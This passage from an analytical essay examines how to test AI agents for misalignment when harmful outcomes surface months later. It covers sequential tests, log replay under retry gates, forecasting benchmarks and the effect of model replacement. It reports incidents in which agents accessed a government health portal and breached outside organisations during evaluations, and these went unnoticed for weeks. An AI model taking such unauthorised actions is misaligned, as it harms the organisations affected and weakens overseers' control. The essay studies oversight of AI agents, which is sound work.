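A permitted false alarm rate of 40% is much higher than the 5% in the running example. Under the rule Sadhuka and colleagues use to divide the permitted error, a test with a 5% limit can raise an alarm only if the set that determines its threshold contains at least 116 successful episodes.

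E-valuator counts steps and tokens, and the tester can check the answer when the episode ends. If outcomes took 90 days, the operator would have to wait that long for the results of the training episodes before using the method. The method could then help the operator cancel individual contracts, but only if the verifier's scores predicted outcomes for the new agent as they had for earlier ones.

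### Choosing tasks and checking changes

Testers can also use fewer runs by choosing tasks carefully. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing tasks on ten agent benchmarks, using published results for 12 to 101 agents on each. One method groups tasks by attributes such as type or source and takes tasks from each group in turn. Using 100 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, this method estimated a GPT-5.2 Codex agent's success rate on the full set to within 0.8 percentage points. The cost fell from $225 to $47.

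Testing the hardest tasks finds more failures than testing randomly chosen ones. When a language model judged the difficulty of each SWE-bench Verified task and the tester ran the hardest fifth, 53.0% of those tasks revealed failures, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. But hard tasks give a poor estimate of the overall success rate. On the same benchmark, one version of this method had a median error of 25.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random choice.

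Harder tasks could also shorten the agent test. Suppose they double both rates of bad outcomes, to 20% for an aligned agent and 40% for a misaligned one. By Wald's approximation, the SPRT would then need about 23 episodes to detect a misaligned agent instead of 54. At one launch a day, the average detection time would fall from 144 days to 113, but at ten a day it would fall only from 95 to 92. The operator would also have to know the new rates, because an aligned agent with 20% bad outcomes on hard tasks would look misaligned if judged by the rates for the original tasks.

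Asgari and colleagues count tasks and dollars. Because they used published results, they neither ran the agents nor waited for outcomes.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, look at changes to an agent already in use, such as adding a retry gate, which refuses any action that a monitoring model scores as too risky and lets the agent try again. Logs from before the change can't show what the agent would do after a refusal, so they replay each logged episode up to the point where the gate would first act. If the gate would never act, the logged outcome still applies. Otherwise, the log only limits the range of possible outcomes, and the tester can restore a saved copy of the system and run the rest of the episode again.

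The test used 7,200 logged episodes from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. An automatic checker counted an episode as harmful if the agent broke a declared safety policy. The next table gives the share of harmful episodes under two retry gates.

| Gate | Log alone | Log and reruns | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

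Approval required a harm rate of at most 25% and a task success rate of at least 37%, with allowance for sampling error. The log alone was not enough to decide either case. With the reruns, gate 1 was rejected and gate 2 was approved, as in the live test. The reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough for both decisions, not counting the calls in the original log.

Logs also need enough detail to establish when each harmful action happened. For a simpler gate that ends the episode instead of allowing another attempt, harm could be shown to be at most 6.4% with this timing. Without it, the limit rose to 15.9%, because the harm might have come before the gate acted. Late outcomes make the timing harder to establish. For example, an audit three months later may find a flaw in a contract but not the negotiation step that caused it.

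Zhao and colleagues count episodes and agent calls, and the checker reports harm immediately. If outcomes took 90 days to arrive, every rerun would add another 90-day wait. The operator would also have to restore the negotiation to its earlier state, including the supplier's position, which is much harder than restoring files.

### Forecasts that take months to resolve

Live forecasting benchmarks have real delays before outcomes are known. The best documented is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), whose organisers release 1,000 questions about future events every two weeks. Half are standard questions, and the other half are about pairs of those questions.

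The standard questions come from two kinds of source. Dataset questions concern regularly updated figures, such as the number of protests in Niger. Forecasters give a separate probability for 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days ahead and for three, five and ten years ahead. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and each resolves when its event is settled. A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

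In the original design, the organisers score an unresolved market question against the crowd's latest forecast. Karger and colleagues argue that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as resolution nears. The weakness of this score as an early signal is that a model can do well simply by agreeing with the crowd. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, reports nine sets of forecasts that correlated above 0.99 with the market price. These forecasters may have copied the price or agreed with it independently. Only resolved outcomes can show whether a forecaster adds information beyond the market price.

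Forecasts greatly outnumber events. ForecastBench (2025), a presentation by the benchmark's team, reports that one model gives about 11,250 answers to a single question set. These answers concern only 500 standard questions. If each date is counted separately, the market questions have 250 outcomes and the dataset questions have 2,000, for a total of 2,250. The paired questions add no new events.

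Those 2,250 outcomes are not independent. The eight outcomes for one dataset question come from the same series, so a lasting change can affect several of them. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5, the eight would provide about as much information as 1.8 independent outcomes. Outcomes of different questions can also share causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of a US recession and a record high in the US stock market, which are unlikely to happen together.

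Adding forecasters doesn't increase the number of events either. Dominus counted 423,396 resolved market forecasts from 572 entries as of 11 August 2026, but these covered only about 3,000 questions, or roughly 140 forecasts per question. A surprising event that makes one model look bad will probably make many others look bad too.

Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes part of this shared luck. On the current main leaderboard, the organisers subtract the market's Brier score on each market question from the forecaster's score. A group of 39 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, answered 90 market questions in July 2024. Two years later, 57 had resolved. The group's Brier score on those was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Even after two years, the 95% interval of −0.0354 to −0.0016 barely excludes zero.

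Most users of the leaderboard want an answer sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), the organisers wait 50 days before ranking a model. GPT-5 entered on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. By day 50, a model that enters every round has submitted four sets of forecasts and has some dataset results at 7 and 30 days, but none at 90. Dominus reports that after 50 days, about 70% of the models in the top quarter for market questions stay there.

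Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) makes a similar point about the benchmark as a whole. Only a fraction of the questions have resolved, and most of those have short horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasting services, so it has an interest in the comparison, but this imbalance is unavoidable in a young benchmark because questions with short horizons resolve first.

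The forecasting website Metaculus runs tests on a shorter cycle. *FutureEval* (2026) describes a main tournament for AI systems that lasts four months and a smaller one that lasts two weeks. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a season in which ten professional forecasters and the AI systems had 99 questions in common. A four-month season therefore produced about as many shared outcomes as the fixed-sample test in the running example requires, before any correction for related events.

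Researchers can avoid the wait by testing models on questions that have already resolved. But *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that most claims of AI matching the best human forecasters rely on such tests, and that live evaluations have not reliably reproduced those results. Karger and colleagues warn that a model may have learned the answers during training. An operator testing a new contract agent has the further problem that last year's audits cover contracts other negotiators signed, so they contain no outcomes for the contracts the agent would have written.

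Forecasting benchmarks measure accuracy, not misalignment, and a forecast usually has no effect on the event it predicts. Their organisers rank models instead of stopping a test once the evidence is strong enough. No published study appears to have tested an agent for misalignment using outcomes that arrive months later, whether the agent forecasts, trades or runs a business.

### How long incidents stay unnoticed

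Incident records show that agents' actions can go unnoticed for weeks even without a planned delay. On 18 June 2026, an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI, the agent's developer, learned of the access in August, 44 to 74 days later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after learning of it.

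On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April, three to four months earlier. The company may have discovered the breaches before it disclosed them, so this gap is an upper limit on how long it took to notice them.

Both cases make a 90-day outcome lag look plausible, but they can't show how often agents cause harm or how much of it people detect. Calculating the rate of harm requires the number of episodes in which harm was possible. For the detection rate, we would need the total number of harmful episodes, including undiscovered ones. Companies may also find incidents that they don't disclose.

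The known lags are also biased towards short ones. By 7 October 2026, only 111 days had passed since 18 June, so any incident from that day with a discovery lag longer than that was still unknown. Suppose discovery lags followed an exponential distribution with an average of 200 days. Only about 43% of incidents from 18 June would have been discovered by then, and their average lag would be about 50 days. Someone who looked only at the known cases would conclude that discovery was four times as fast as it was.

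### When a new version replaces the agent under test

An operator may replace an agent before its outcomes arrive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that a model stays at the top of its capability index for a median of about seven weeks. ForecastBench's 50-day wait is about as long, so a model that leads when it enters may no longer lead when its ranking appears.

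Suppose the operator in the running example switches to the leading model every 49 days, though losing the top position doesn't force anyone to stop using a model. At one launch a day, each version runs 49 episodes, fewer than the 54 the SPRT needs on average. At ten a day, each version runs 490 episodes, which is usually enough, but the verdict comes on day 95 on average, 46 days after the operator has replaced the version.

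Replacement limits how many episodes a misaligned version runs. At ten launches a day, an operator who kept the version until the test ended would launch about 950 episodes instead of 490. The verdict comes too late to prevent those 490 launches, but it can prompt the operator to inspect contracts whose flaws have not yet surfaced. If the successor is also misaligned, the harm continues.

The operator should also start a new running total for each version. If the old version is aligned and the new one is not, the old version's 49 outcomes lower the total by 1.8 on average, most of the way to the lower boundary of −2.25. Carrying this total over may lead the operator to clear the new version because of the old version's outcomes. With one launch a day, a replacement on day 49 and a 90-day lag, every result until about day 139 comes from the old version.

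The relevance of old results to the successor depends on how much the two versions have in common. Suppose one version in ten is misaligned. With the running example's error rates, an alarm raises the probability that the old version is misaligned to 67%, and clearing the version lowers it to 1.2%. Suppose also that the successor inherits the old version's status with some probability, and is otherwise as likely to be misaligned as any new version. The next table shows the resulting probability that the successor is misaligned.

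| Probability that the successor inherits the old status | Successor misaligned, after an alarm | Successor misaligned, after clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 38% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 61% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 67% | 1.2% |

An old version's good record carries over only partly to its successor. If the chance of inheritance is 50%, the successor's probability of misalignment can't fall below 5%, however many good outcomes the old version has. More episodes of the old version would only make the operator more certain about that version, which is no longer in use.

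There is little direct evidence about how much versions of an agent have in common. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs from 99 logged episodes, and it reproduced none of them, while the original model reproduced them all. The old log therefore couldn't be used to determine any of the new model's outcomes. A tester would have to use similar cases, set bounds on the possible harm or run the episodes again from the first step. The two models may still cause harm at the same rate, because agents can take different actions in every episode and have bad outcomes equally often.

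Bhardwaj recommends finishing a test in less time than developers typically take to update a model. That is impossible at any launch rate when outcomes take 90 days to arrive and a new version comes out every seven weeks. The operator can instead keep one version fixed until its outcomes arrive. Metaculus kept its own AI forecasters the same all season, but other entrants could switch to newer models partway through, so their final scores may combine the results of several versions.

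An operator can keep testing a fixed version without using it for all the work. The operator could give most episodes to the newer version and a few to the old one, but the test result would still apply to the old version. Results from several versions would show how much their rates of bad outcomes differ, and so how well one version's record can predict the next version's. With a new version every seven weeks, the operator would launch only seven or eight in a year, and the last of their outcomes would arrive 90 days after the year ends.
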